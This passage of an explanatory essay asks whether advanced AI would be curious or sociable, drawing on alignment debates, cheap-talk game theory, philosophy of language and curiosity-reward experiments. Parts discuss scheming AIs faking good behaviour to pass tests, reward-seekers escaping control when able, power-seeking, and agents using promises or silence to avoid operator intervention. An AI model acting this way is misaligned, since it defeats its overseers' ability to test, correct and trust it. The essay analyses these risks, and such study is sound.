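In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry takes up Drexler's point and says that if nobody asks a language model anything, it will sit there "until the end of time". The agents in *Read and Ignore* behaved a little like this, since most of their runs without a task were idle. But a developer can run an agent continuously and tell it to find its own work. Its behavior then depends on its training, and training on long projects could reward persistence and reluctance to be interrupted. Natural selection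 may not be the only way to produce such traits.

Drexler makes a good case against assuming that an AI has drives by default. The persona selection model doesn't rely on that assumption, though. It predicts human-like behaviour because the system learned from human text, so it wouldn't predict such behaviour in a system that learned from none. Drexler's objection is more damaging to arguments that infer a desire to survive directly from great intelligence.

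### Whether safe motives have to be human

Carlsmith's main reply to Yudkowsky and Soares doesn't depend on whether an AI's motives are alien. By "human-like" he means built from concepts that people share, so an AI that wanted only paperclips would have human-like motives if it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as we do. He accepts that if an AI used all its power to pursue its own vision of the long-term future, the result would be disastrous unless its values were exactly right, even if they were human-like. Even an AI with perfect values would have reason to take over, though it would use its power well.

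He therefore wants developers to instead build an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. The motives that matter most for this apply to actions rather than outcomes. For example, an AI that refuses to lie won't lie now, even if it foresees that refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. An AI that wants to minimise lying would tell one lie now to prevent the five.

Carlsmith thinks motives of this kind can be slightly off without causing disaster. He imagines one AI that values honesty and another that values "schmonesty", a strange concept that agreed with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The second AI is dangerous only if it meets one of those cases and schmonesty then permits something catastrophic. He compares this with software that recognises cats using inhuman cues. A carefully doctored image can fool it, but it still works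 well on most new photographs. It would need a far more accurate concept of a cat to produce the most cat-like image possible.

This works less well if the AI is searching hard for the best way to achieve something. Suppose it can think of 500 honest plans for making money and 500 dishonest ones, and its concept of honesty is slightly off, so it mistakes 1% of the dishonest plans for honest ones. It is left with 505 plans, of which 5 are dishonest. If it chose at random, it would pick a dishonest plan about 1% of the time. But if those 5 plans make the most money and it chooses by profit, it will pick a dishonest plan every time.

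Carlsmith knows about this problem, which researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. He expects people will want at least some AIs to pursue results over several years, so he can't avoid the problem by limiting every AI to short-term goals. Part of his answer is to restrict the AI's opportunities as well as its motives. If there are few ways to seize power, an AI with a rough concept of honesty has fewer plans to reject.

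The rest of his answer depends on whether good behaviour carries over from training to new situations. Developers can safely train an AI only where it has no real chance of taking over, and it then has to behave well the first time it gets one. Greater opportunities might tempt it the way power corrupts people, or might reveal that its refusals were shallow. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations unlike those it was trained in, because it would be more intelligent and have more options.

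Carlsmith thinks developers could make this step smaller. They could increase an AI's intelligence only while it has no chance of taking over, test it thoroughly at that level, and only then give it more freedom. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real work, so that it could not tell a dangerous opportunity from a case its developers were checking.

All of this assumes that the AI isn't faking. A schemer would behave well in order to gain its developers' trust, whereas cat-recognition software never classifies photographs correctly for that reason. The behavioral selection model makes the problem look worse. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that developers could convincingly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that its developers would then try to train this behavior out of it, while a schemer would decline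 because it wants to be put to use. Repeated testing might therefore remove reward-seekers and leave schemers.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay makes the related objection that an AI that wants only reward will work reliably as long as it can't escape its developers' control, but it would be no surprise if it escaped once it could. Its motive is the same in both cases, so a long record of good behaviour doesn't show that the motive is safe. Carlsmith agrees that scheming has to be ruled out separately before tests of this kind mean much. He thinks relying on alien drives in a superintelligence is extremely dangerous, and hopes that weaker AIs can help people find another way of building one.

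### What each view predicts for curiosity and sociability

None of these writers gives a complete forecast of how curious or sociable an advanced AI would be, but their arguments have different implications.

| View | Curiosity | Sociability |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral selection | The AI investigates, or shows interest, wherever this earned reward. Any of several motives could be behind it. | The AI is warm towards whoever influences its reward. It may or may not care about them. |
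| Persona selection | The AI is as curious as the character it plays, including about things that are of no use to it. | The AI shows the character's affection and concern, and perhaps its resentment. |
| Alien motives | The AI investigates whatever serves its goals. Any taste for discovery is unlikely to look much like ours. | The AI understands people well, but may want only something that used to come with their approval. |
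| Drexler | The AI investigates when a task calls for it. | The AI talks when someone prompts it or gives it a role, and doesn't miss company. |

Carlsmith's position is compatible with every row, because he is concerned with whether the AI would seize power to get what it wants. An AI that was passionate about beetles, or had no interest in anyone, would be safe in his sense if it reliably refused to seize power.

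Researchers could test the two selection models against each other by changing different parts of training. A reader of Mallen and Shlegeris's post suggested that long exercises in which an AI repeatedly searches the web and studies the results would train a kind of curiosity. If reward is the main influence, these exercises should make an AI more inquisitive, and raters who dislike small talk should make it more reserved. If character is the main influence, stories should matter as well. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding more descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text made the assistant better behaved. Researchers could instead add stories about AIs that love company, or AIs that prefer to work alone on hard problems, and see which assistants start conversations when nobody rewards them for it.

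## Reasons an AI would have to talk with people or stay silent

A language model might start conversations because characters in its training text do. An agent not trained on such text would need another reason to talk. If it had an account on the bicycle forum, it would have at least seven options.

- It can read without posting. This costs little, reveals little about the agent, and gives it everything people have already written.
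- It can ask. Mechanics notice many things they never write down, and an owner whose creak went away rarely comes back to say so.
- It can answer. Good answers earn a reputation, which may later bring access or a moderator's role. If the agent cares about riders, answering may also be the most direct way to help them.
- It can argue. People who disagree with it will look for its mistakes without being paid to, and readers may change their minds.
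- It can persuade people to do things it can't do itself, such as opening up a wheel hub, pressing a manufacturer for a recall or voting against a ban on AI accounts.
- It can trade, for example by offering a diagnosis in return for data, money or an hour of someone's work.
- It can ignore the forum and spend its time elsewhere.

An agent that enjoys company has a further reason to post, and may prefer a long argument to a quick answer.

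Talking can also bring the agent allies. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides on game theory (Dean, 2017), describes villagers who each decide whether to hunt. If everyone goes, each gains 1, but if anyone stays home, the hunters get nothing. Each villager also has a private cost of hunting, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to slightly more than 1. If they can't talk, nobody hunts, because each villager doubts that all the others will go. If they first say yes or no, everyone whose cost is below 1 can say yes, and they hunt if everyone does. With four villagers and costs of up to 1.1, the hunt goes ahead 68% of the time. An AI that needed four workshops to test the same part would have a similar reason to post.

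Silence has advantages too. Writing a post and waiting for replies takes time. A question shows readers what the agent doesn't know and may suggest what it is planning, and a moderator might remove it. Bostrom points out that the usual formula for the value of information, which never gives a negative result, assumes other agents can't see into the one that is learning. Asking a question partly breaks that assumption. Finally, the agent may already be able to predict what people would say.

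### The price of a question

Suppose the agent has to choose between two repair methods. Choosing the right one adds 100 to its score, and choosing the wrong one adds nothing. Posting a question subtracts 2. Half the time somebody replies with the correct answer, and otherwise nobody replies.

If the agent is 60% confident in one method, it expects 60 without asking. If it asks, it gets 100 when an answer comes and expects 60 when none does, an average of 80. The question is worth 20, so the agent asks. At 98% confidence, asking raises the expected payoff only from 98 to 99. The question is worth 1 and costs 2, so the agent stays silent. With confidence $p$, a question is worth

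$$0.5 \times 100\,(1-p)$$

and the agent stops asking once $p$ passes 96%. Exposure makes it stop sooner. If each question also carries a 1% chance of a ban that would cost the agent 500, the price rises from 2 to 7, and it stops at 86%. An agent with something to hide would therefore ask less than an honest one of the same ability.

People's replies are sometimes wrong. If one person always replies but is right only 80% of the time, the reply is useless once the agent is more than 80% confident, even if asking has no downside, because a contrary answer would no longer change its choice. A group can remain useful at higher confidence. If three such people make their mistakes independently and all contradict the agent, it should change its mind even if it was 98% confident. But this would happen so rarely that consulting all three at that confidence is worth only about 0.24.

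So a more capable agent would ask less, all else being equal, but it may also have more at stake. If the right method is worth 10,000, a question at 98% confidence is worth 100, and the agent goes back to asking. The value of the human's time can change as well. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents with several tasks that share one human. An agent that searches for a missing fact itself leaves that person free to help with other tasks, but if it asks, it may be able to do other work while it waits for a reply. If millions of agents wanted answers from the same few expert mechanics, the mechanics' attention would become scarce.

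An advanced AI could best predict replies that are based on general knowledge. It might know what any mechanic would say about worn brake pads and still not know whether a particular rider heard a grinding noise this morning. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) built a test for agents around facts like the rider's, which appear neither in a person's request nor in any record. Each task is a mathematical planning problem, so a program can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best plan. A good agent asks only about the few facts that matter.

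People also know what they want, or decide it when someone asks. An AI could often guess their answer, and very well with enough cameras and microphones. But predicting that someone would agree is different from getting their agreement. An AI that wants permission before it acts, like Byrnes's imagined paperclip-maker, still has to ask even when it is 99% sure of the answer. An AI that only wants to know what people will do doesn't have this reason to ask.

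Today's systems don't reliably make this calculation on their own. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) told several AI models the penalty for asking a question and raised it from 1 to 10. The best policy was to ask until the penalty reached about 5.3, then act. No model's rate of asking tracked the penalty. Pixtral asked every time, while Llama asked in only 19–29% of cases, even when the penalty was low. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) had more success by building the calculation into an assistant called REVOIR. On one benchmark, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a system trained specifically to ask for clarification, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than an assistant that always asked.

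### From curiosity to conversation

Curiosity might give an agent a reason to talk even when it has no task that requires an answer. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, a draft research agenda, argues that curiosity creates pressure to expand one's abilities, including the ability to communicate. Csaky defines curiosity as a reward for learning progress,

$$r = L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}$$

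where $L$ measures how badly the agent's model predicts a recent stretch of experience, before and after the agent updates the model. Like a reward for information gain, this gives the agent nothing for watching random noise or for going over what it already knows.

A curious agent of this kind will sometimes learn more slowly because it can't see, do, remember or compute enough. It then has a reason to use resources to ease whichever limit is holding it back most. People can see and do things that it can't, so talking to them is one way to ease that limit.

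This argument is sound, but it doesn't favour conversation over the alternatives. Suppose a talk with a mechanic would cut the agent's prediction error by 0.5, and a camera in the workshop would cut it by 1, each at a cost of 0.2. The net gains are 0.3 and 0.8, so the agent chooses the camera. Csaky accepts that communication is an action like any other, which the agent should choose only if the expected gain in prediction, control or coordination exceeds the cost. Csaky also suggests that an agent might plan better by writing compact notes to itself, a benefit of language that doesn't require anyone to talk to.

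This agent could also lose interest in people, as could an agent rewarded for information gain. Csaky expects an agent's curiosity to shift to harder subjects as its abilities grow, and says that nobody a thousand years ago could have been curious about differential topology, a branch of modern mathematics.

An AI under pressure to communicate is not necessarily under pressure to be honest or kind. It might learn more about how people behave by posting something inflammatory about helmets than by asking a polite question.

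Csaky proposes experiments but reports no results. One prediction is that agents will invest in better senses, actions or communication only when this improves their long-term return. Csaky would count it against the theory if agents never invested despite clear gains, or always invested too much regardless of what they had to give up. The first experiments would use simple grid worlds, then interactive puzzles.

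A more direct test would add a helper who knows a hidden rule of the grid world and charges for each answer, and a sensor that reveals the same rule for a different price. A curious agent should use whichever is cheaper. If it kept talking to the helper after learning everything the helper knew, curiosity wouldn't explain that, and researchers would have to look for something like a social drive.

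### What people could believe

An agent can gain influence, trades or allies by talking only if people believe at least some of what it says. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of this problem. It covers cheap talk, meaning messages that take no effort or resources to send, commit nobody to anything, and can't be checked by the listener.

Suppose a parts shop runs the bicycle agent. From a rider's photos, the agent can tell exactly how worn a bicycle is on a scale from 0 to 1. The rider knows only that every value is equally likely. If the wear is $\omega$, the rider wants to spend $\omega$ on parts, while the agent wants the rider to spend $\omega + b$. The rider knows the bias $b$, which measures how far apart their interests are. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual spending and the amount they wanted.

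The agent can't credibly report an exact number in this situation. If riders believed the agent's number, an agent with a bias of 0.1 would report 0.6 when the wear was 0.5. If riders then subtracted 0.1 from every report, the agent would report 0.7, and each further correction would lead it to exaggerate more.

The agent can still tell the truth if its reports are vague. With a bias of 0.1, it can say "light wear" below 0.3 and "heavy wear" above it. A rider who hears "light" spends 0.15, and one who hears "heavy" spends 0.65, the middle of each range. When the wear is 0.2, the agent would like the rider to spend 0.3. It tells the truth because 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65 is. The boundary has to be at 0.3 because the agent there wants the rider to spend 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts.

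The same condition has to hold at every boundary when there are more messages. It makes each range longer than the one below it by $4b$. If the first range has length $\ell$ and there are $N$ ranges, their lengths must add up to 1:

$$N\ell + 2N(N-1)b = 1$$

Since $\ell$ has to be greater than zero, $N$ messages are possible only if

$$2N(N-1)b < 1$$

A bias of 0.01 allows seven distinguishable messages, and a bias of 0.1 allows two. At 0.25 or higher, only one message is possible, so at 0.3 the agent can't tell the rider anything.

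At a bias of 0.1, even two messages reduce the rider's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. They also help the agent, because in this version of the model the adviser and the listener both do better when the messages carry more information, whatever the bias (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4*). A biased agent would therefore gain from being able to prove that it was telling the truth.

But a shared interest doesn't guarantee communication. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes the babbling equilibrium, which exists in every cheap-talk game. In it, the listener ignores all messages, so the speaker has no reason to make them informative, and the listener is therefore right to ignore them. If riders dismissed every AI post as noise, an AI that wanted exactly what they wanted might have no reason to write anything useful.

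Language models reveal much more than the theory predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the adviser's role, with biases from 0 to 0.12. The models typically stated the true value plus their bias, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the true value. At a bias of 0.12, the messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. The stronger reasoning models were able to be strategically vague, but didn't do it unless prompted. When told how many ranges to use, they could often work out the correct ones, and one model did so in 99% of its messages.

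*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews experiments in which people also reveal more than the theory predicts. The models may have learned to do this from human text or from training in honesty, and the adviser experiment doesn't separate the two. Either way, the experiment is poor evidence about an agent that learned to talk only because talking earned reward. That agent would have more reason to behave as Crawford and Sobel predict.

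A more serious gap between the model and an advanced AI is that the rider in the model knows the bias, while people might have no idea what an AI wants. They could still give more weight to advice that goes against the AI's likely interests, as a rider could when a shop's agent says to buy nothing.

### What makes talk more credible

Repeated contact gives an agent a reason to protect the trust it has earned. Suppose people's trust is worth $w$ to it at each future step, and one lie would gain it $g$ now but end that trust for good. With a discount factor $\gamma$, it tells the truth when

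$$\frac{\gamma w}{1-\gamma} > g$$

If $w$ is 1 and $g$ is 20, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 lies, because the trust is worth only 9. At 0.99 the trust is worth 99 and the agent is honest. But the prospect of losing trust deters lying only if people eventually discover the lie and know whom to blame. An agent that can open a new account and quickly win the same trust again has much less to lose.

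Concern for reputation can also make advice worse. Sobel notes that it can make messages more or less informative, depending on the situation. An agent that wants to look like an expert may withhold weak but surprising evidence that a popular brake is unsafe, because it would look incompetent if the brake turned out to be safe.

Verifiable claims work very differently from cheap talk. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove that she plays at least as well as she just did but can't prove that she plays no better. If four repair agents give advice that works 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of the time, and each has records to prove it, the best agent will publish its records, because otherwise riders will assume the average, 60%. The average of the rest is then 50%, so the 70% agent publishes too, and the 50% agent follows. Riders can then work out that the silent agent succeeds 30% of the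 time, provided they know that the records exist and that publishing them costs nothing.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two extremes, one in which a speaker can withhold information but not lie, and one in which it can lie freely. A forum is somewhere in between, because riders can check whether a bolt size is right but not whether the agent hopes they have a nice ride.

The most valuable thing an AI could let others check would be its motives. Bostrom suggests that an agent might give itself the terminal goal of honouring its commitments and let others verify that it had done so, because otherwise it would miss out on deals with partners who couldn't trust it. Without a reliable way to read goals from inside a network, those partners can't tell whether an AI that says "I keep my promises" is telling the truth.

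Having more to talk about can help even a biased agent. Wolitzky describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two products and wants the buyer to choose either one. Each product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. The buyer would learn nothing from praise for both products, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains as well.

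People can also consult several advisers. In a simple case Wolitzky describes, two advisers both know the truth. If they disagree, the listener does something they both dislike, so neither can gain by lying alone. This protects the listener less if the advisers are copies of one AI, since copies may tell the same lie without arranging it.

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that an unreliable channel can also help. If messages are sometimes replaced by random ones, an adviser can convey some information even at biases between 0.25 and 0.5, where reliable cheap talk conveys none. A rider who receives "light wear" has to allow for an error, and so spends a little more than the message suggests. That spending is closer to what the adviser wanted, so the adviser has less reason to exaggerate.

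### Whether people could understand it

Credibility matters only if people can understand the agent. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Shortly before this, he says that in a country with entirely strange traditions, we might master the language and still not understand the people. For Wittgenstein, words get their meaning from the activities they belong to, such as greeting, promising and complaining of pain. A lion doesn't take part in most of these activities, so we might translate its words without knowing what it was doing with them.

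Suppose an agent that learned entirely from rewards for balancing an electricity grid wrote "I promise to wait". People use those words as part of a practice that includes trust, blame and apology. The agent might use them only because they make operators less likely to intervene. Its sentence would be grammatical, but people wouldn't know what to expect from the agent.

One reply is that we already understand quite a lot about lions, because they get hungry, feel threatened and protect their young. The agent doesn't have even that much in common with us, but it might still share some of our problems. If Bostrom is right about instrumental convergence, an agent with very strange goals would still have reasons to care about running out of time, losing resources or being wrong, and a conversation could start with those shared concerns.

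The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied differently in *Kinds of Minds* (1996). He thought we could understand a talking lion perfectly well, but that it would tell us almost nothing about ordinary lions, because language would make its mind so different from theirs. Similarly, if developers taught the grid agent to talk by training it on human conversation, its explanations might be perfectly clear but reveal little about the part of it that learned to balance the grid.

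Donald Davidson argued in the 1970s that a speaker we could interpret must share most of our beliefs. To work out what someone's words mean, we need to know what they believe, but we usually need to understand their words to know what they believe. An interpreter can break this circle only by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about the things around them, an assumption called the principle of charity. If an agent says "flat" whenever a tyre has no air in it, we take the word to mean what we mean by it. If it then says "flat" about one fully inflated tyre, we can treat that as a mistake only because it agreed with us in all the other cases. If it seemed to be wrong about everything, we would have no reason to think we had translated it correctly.

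Davidson concluded that it makes no sense to suppose a speaker has a complete view of the world that nobody could translate into our language. If he is right, any AI we could recognise as talking would agree with us about many ordinary things. It could still have alien goals. The AI that wants titanium cubes would agree with us about titanium, arithmetic and tomorrow's weather. Davidson later argued that interpretation also requires some shared values, which would make this AI harder to interpret. We could still make sense of its efforts to save energy and avoid damage.

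Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that this view makes reality depend too much on what we can understand. He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They couldn't understand some of our physics, but they would be wrong to conclude that it meant nothing. A superintelligence might have thoughts that are similarly beyond us. The objection is convincing about the limits of our understanding, but it doesn't rule out partial communication, since adults talk to nine-year-olds all the time and do most of the adjusting.

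In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed that we assume a speaker's beliefs and desires connect with each other and with the world much as ours do, rather than assuming, as Davidson did, that the speaker is mostly right. We can then attribute a false belief to them if we would have made the same mistake in their position. This often works better with people, but it is a poor guide to a mind that doesn't work like ours. Davidson's assumption requires less similarity, because an agent that gets things done in the world has to be right about much of it, however it is built.

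Bostrom allows for a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires, but which still pursues a goal very effectively. Davidson's argument might show that such a system wasn't really speaking, but not that it was harmless.

An agent would also have less reason to ask people questions if it often misunderstood the answers. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* found that a question was worth much less to the models it tested unless the person answered in the robot's own vocabulary. In the example of the two repair methods, if the agent could understand only one correct answer in ten, a question at 60% confidence would be worth 2 instead of 20, and would barely be worth asking. An agent that expected to ask many questions might learn our language first.

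A language model starts with our language and most of our ordinary beliefs about brakes, weather and Saturdays, so it is easy to interpret by Davidson's standard. If it tells a rider, "I've been worrying about your brakes," she knows what the sentence means, whether or not she should treat it as testimony. The danger is that she will assume the model has the same motive for saying it as a friend would. A clumsy message from the grid agent wouldn't lead her to assume that, and anyone who knew what the agent had been rewarded for would have at least a clue to why it sent the message.

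## Experiments that reward agents for curiosity or social influence

An agent that learned to balance an electricity grid from rewards alone would have no human habits to copy, so whether it took an interest in people would depend on its reward function. Researchers have trained many agents from rewards alone, mostly in video games and small simulated worlds. They reward the agent for curiosity or influence, start it from random settings, and see what it learns.

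### Three kinds of intrinsic reward

The simplest way to make an agent curious is to reward it for being wrong about what happens next. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used this reward:

$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is a list of numbers, called features, that describes the next screen. $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the agent's prediction of that list, and $\eta$ scales the reward. If $\eta$ is 1 and the agent predicts (2, 5) but observes (2, 1), the squared difference is 16 and the reward is half that, 8.

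This agent goes wherever its predictions are worst, which may be somewhere new or somewhere random. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original artificial curiosity of 1991 had this weakness. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Schmidhuber, and later Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, proposed the first remedy, which was to reward learning progress. The reward is then the drop in prediction error, as in Csaky's proposal.

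Suppose an agent visits three objects four times each.

| Object | Error on each visit | Total reward for error | Total reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lock that follows a rule | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 15 | 7 |
| Television showing random pictures | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for error prefers the television. One rewarded for progress prefers the lock, and leaves once it has learned the rule.

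Schmidhuber later described progress as compression in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), where the agent earns reward for discovering regularities that let it store its observations more compactly. If a light alternates between red and green a thousand times, the agent needs a thousand bits to record the sequence before it notices the pattern, and only a few bits afterwards. He also cites general relativity, which compactly explained many observations that didn't fit Newton's theory.

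Empowerment rewards control instead of learning. The formula Cannell uses defines it as the greatest possible mutual information, in bits, between an agent's actions and its later observations. An agent that can step in four directions has 2 bits in the middle of an empty room, the same as the toddler whose four sounds each brought a different response. In a corner, two of the steps run into a wall and leave the agent where it was, so it has only three possible outcomes and $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. With two steps from the middle, it can end up on nine different squares, which gives 3.17 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which measures the empowerment of a person working alongside a robot, counts the whole path instead of the endpoint. This gives the agent 4 bits, because its sixteen possible two-step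 routes all differ.

An agent that seeks empowerment therefore moves towards places where its actions can most affect what it observes. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses that empowerment measures only what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. A forum agent of this kind might try to become a moderator but never use its new powers. Designers can choose which observations count. If they counted only replies to the agent's posts, it would look for readers whose replies depended on what it wrote.

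### Playing for no points

Pathak and colleagues wanted their agent to ignore things that had nothing to do with it. An agent watching leaves in a breeze will never predict where each leaf goes, so it could stay curious about them forever. The researchers therefore trained a network to identify each of the agent's actions from the screens before and after it. Leaves don't help identify the action, so training doesn't push the network to include them in its features.

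They tested the agent in the game *Doom*, where it had to find a vest somewhere in nine rooms and got no reward until it did. When the shortest route took 270 steps, a standard learner never found the vest and the curious agent always did. At 350 steps, the curious agent got a perfect score in two of three training runs. Agents that received random numbers in place of the curiosity reward never reached the vest even on the shorter route, so an extra source of reward alone doesn't explain the curious agent's success.

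In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent rewarded only for curiosity crossed more than 30% of the first level. It learned to kill or dodge enemies, probably because dying early would have kept it from seeing anything new. It then reached a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. When the researchers moved this agent to the third level, it developed something like boredom. It covered an average distance of 319 at first, but only 98 after further training there. It had reached a point it couldn't pass, had nothing left to be surprised by, and gradually lost its skills.

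In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) extended this work to 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They removed the score and the end-of-game signal, so the agent couldn't learn directly that dying was bad. The curious agent still scored more points than one acting at random in about three-quarters of the Atari games.

The agent also avoided dying, but only because death sent it back to the start of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, since nobody had rewarded the agent for survival. But its reward would have encouraged it to die if each death had led to new scenery.

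Burda and colleagues trained both players in the table-tennis game *Pong* by rewarding curiosity. The rallies grew longer until they exceeded what the game software could handle and the colours on the screen began to change. The players, which shared part of one network, sustained the rallies because long exchanges kept producing new situations. Neither was rewarded for company, although someone watching might think they were enjoying the game together.

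### *Montezuma's Revenge* and the noisy television

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test of exploration because its rewards are far apart. To get the first one, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down again, avoid an enemy, and climb another ladder to a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that a well-known learner that explored by occasionally acting at random scored 0 after 200 million frames.

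Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, made progress with a different measure of novelty. They took a network with random settings, never trained it, and had a second network learn to reproduce its output for each screen the agent saw. The second network does this well for familiar screens and badly for new ones, so its error can serve as a curiosity bonus. These were the average scores:

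| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Agent with the random-network bonus | 8,152 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Best comparable earlier method | 3,700 |
| Same learning algorithm with no bonus | 2,497 |
| Agent with a bonus for failing to predict the next screen | 400 |

The agent with the ordinary prediction bonus did worse than the agent with no bonus. It had settled into moving back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to sometimes repeat the previous action at random, so an agent at a doorway could never be sure which room it would be in next, and it kept earning the bonus for surprise.

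This is the noisy-TV problem, named after a thought experiment about an agent that can't stop watching static. Pathak and colleagues' features protect against some versions of it. When they replaced 40% of the agent's view in *Doom* with white noise, the agent still got a perfect score, because the noise had nothing to do with its actions. The protection fails if the agent can cause the noise. The *Large-Scale Study* added a television to a maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. Agents learned to reach the goal far more slowly, though some eventually did.

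The random-network bonus avoids the problem at the doorway because the agent only has to recognise the current screen, not predict the next one. It may still be vulnerable to a television that never shows the same picture twice. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) again rewards agents for improving their predictions, which Pathak and colleagues considered impractical to compute in 2017. It tests this on a grid of 900 squares, half of which show random television pictures.

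Once the agent with this bonus had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments stayed novel because the agent rarely survived long enough to get used to them. The agent also failed to plan ahead. To finish the first level, a player has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier ones, and the agent did this only rarely, and by accident.

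A human forum might work like the television for an agent rewarded for surprise, with posting as the remote control. People are hard to predict, so the agent could keep provoking unpredictable replies without learning anything from them, though it might look like an enthusiastic member.

### Rewarding influence over others

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a drive that concerned each other. An agent $k$ received $\alpha e + \beta c$, where $e$ is its ordinary reward from the game and $c$ is its influence on the other agents' actions:

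$$c = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s)\;\big\|\;p(a^j \mid s)\,\big]$$

The first probability is how likely agent $j$ is to take each action given what $k$ actually did. The second is the average over everything $k$ might have done. $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart the two are. Suppose $j$ would go up with probability 0.5 on average, but goes up with probability 0.9 after seeing $k$ move. $k$'s influence is then 0.53 bits. If $j$ would have done the same regardless of what $k$ did, the influence is zero.

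The agents played two apple-gathering games. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if an agent spends time cleaning a river, and in *Harvest*, greedy picking leaves fewer apples for everyone. Selfish agents tend to do badly in both. Groups that included agents with the influence reward eventually collected more apples in total than groups without it, which hardly learned anything useful in *Harvest*.

In one *Cleanup* run, the agent with the influence reward learned to move only when it was going after an apple. A neighbour that couldn't see the apple could infer from the agent's movement that there was one, although nobody had given the agents a language or told them to signal. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of bees.

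In another experiment, agents could send each other a symbol at every step. These messages were cheap talk, and without the influence reward they had almost no effect on what other agents did, as in the babbling equilibrium. With the reward, agents used symbols more consistently to indicate what they were doing, and listeners responded at certain moments. An agent's influence rose above its average in fewer than 10% of steps, since listeners could ignore messages that didn't help them. In *Cleanup*, the best results came from training the messages on influence alone, with no reward for apples.

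Agents that were influenced more also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. This fits the idea that the messages were useful, but agents that had learned the game better might both listen more and earn more. Jaques and colleagues also note that their agents met repeatedly, so an agent that sent false messages would have lost its influence. They say the same result is not guaranteed between agents that meet only once.

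The influence reward produces some of what we have called sociability. In a third experiment, each agent learned to predict the others and was rewarded for influencing another agent only when that agent was in view. Agents therefore had to pay attention to each other and had a reason to stay close. Jaques and colleagues compare this to people's wish to spend time together.

But the reward doesn't depend on how the other agent fares. Raising the chance that a neighbour walks towards an apple from 0.5 to 0.9 earns as much as raising the chance that it walks into a dead end by the same amount. Helpful signals were the better strategy in the apple games because the listeners were learning which actions brought them reward. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence through actions might not be cooperative in other settings. They describe an earlier project in which Guckelsberger and colleagues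 tried to build the ultimate video-game enemy. Characters built to seek influence over the player's next situation mostly just stayed close to the player, which a player who didn't know the reward could have mistaken for affection.

### Language models that explore

A language model knows a lot before it acts, which can make it explore too little. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed models in three text-based worlds: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. They gave the models no task, told them to find out as much as they could, and allowed up to 100 steps. They measured coverage, the share of a prepared list of places, objects and facts that each model discovered.

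Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, covered 28.5% on average. After reinforcement learning on tasks in these worlds, its coverage fell to 18.8%. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 22.2% to 12.6%. Before the training, Qwen2.5-7B took between 37 and 63 steps on average, depending on the world. Afterward, it stopped after 7 to 12. Training the models to complete tasks made them explore less when they had no task.

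If long exercises in searching and studying do train a kind of curiosity, as has been suggested, the effect probably depends on whether they reward finding things out, since rewarding agents for finishing tasks had the opposite effect here. This result may not apply to more capable models, since Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% even though its developer, Anthropic, also uses reinforcement learning.

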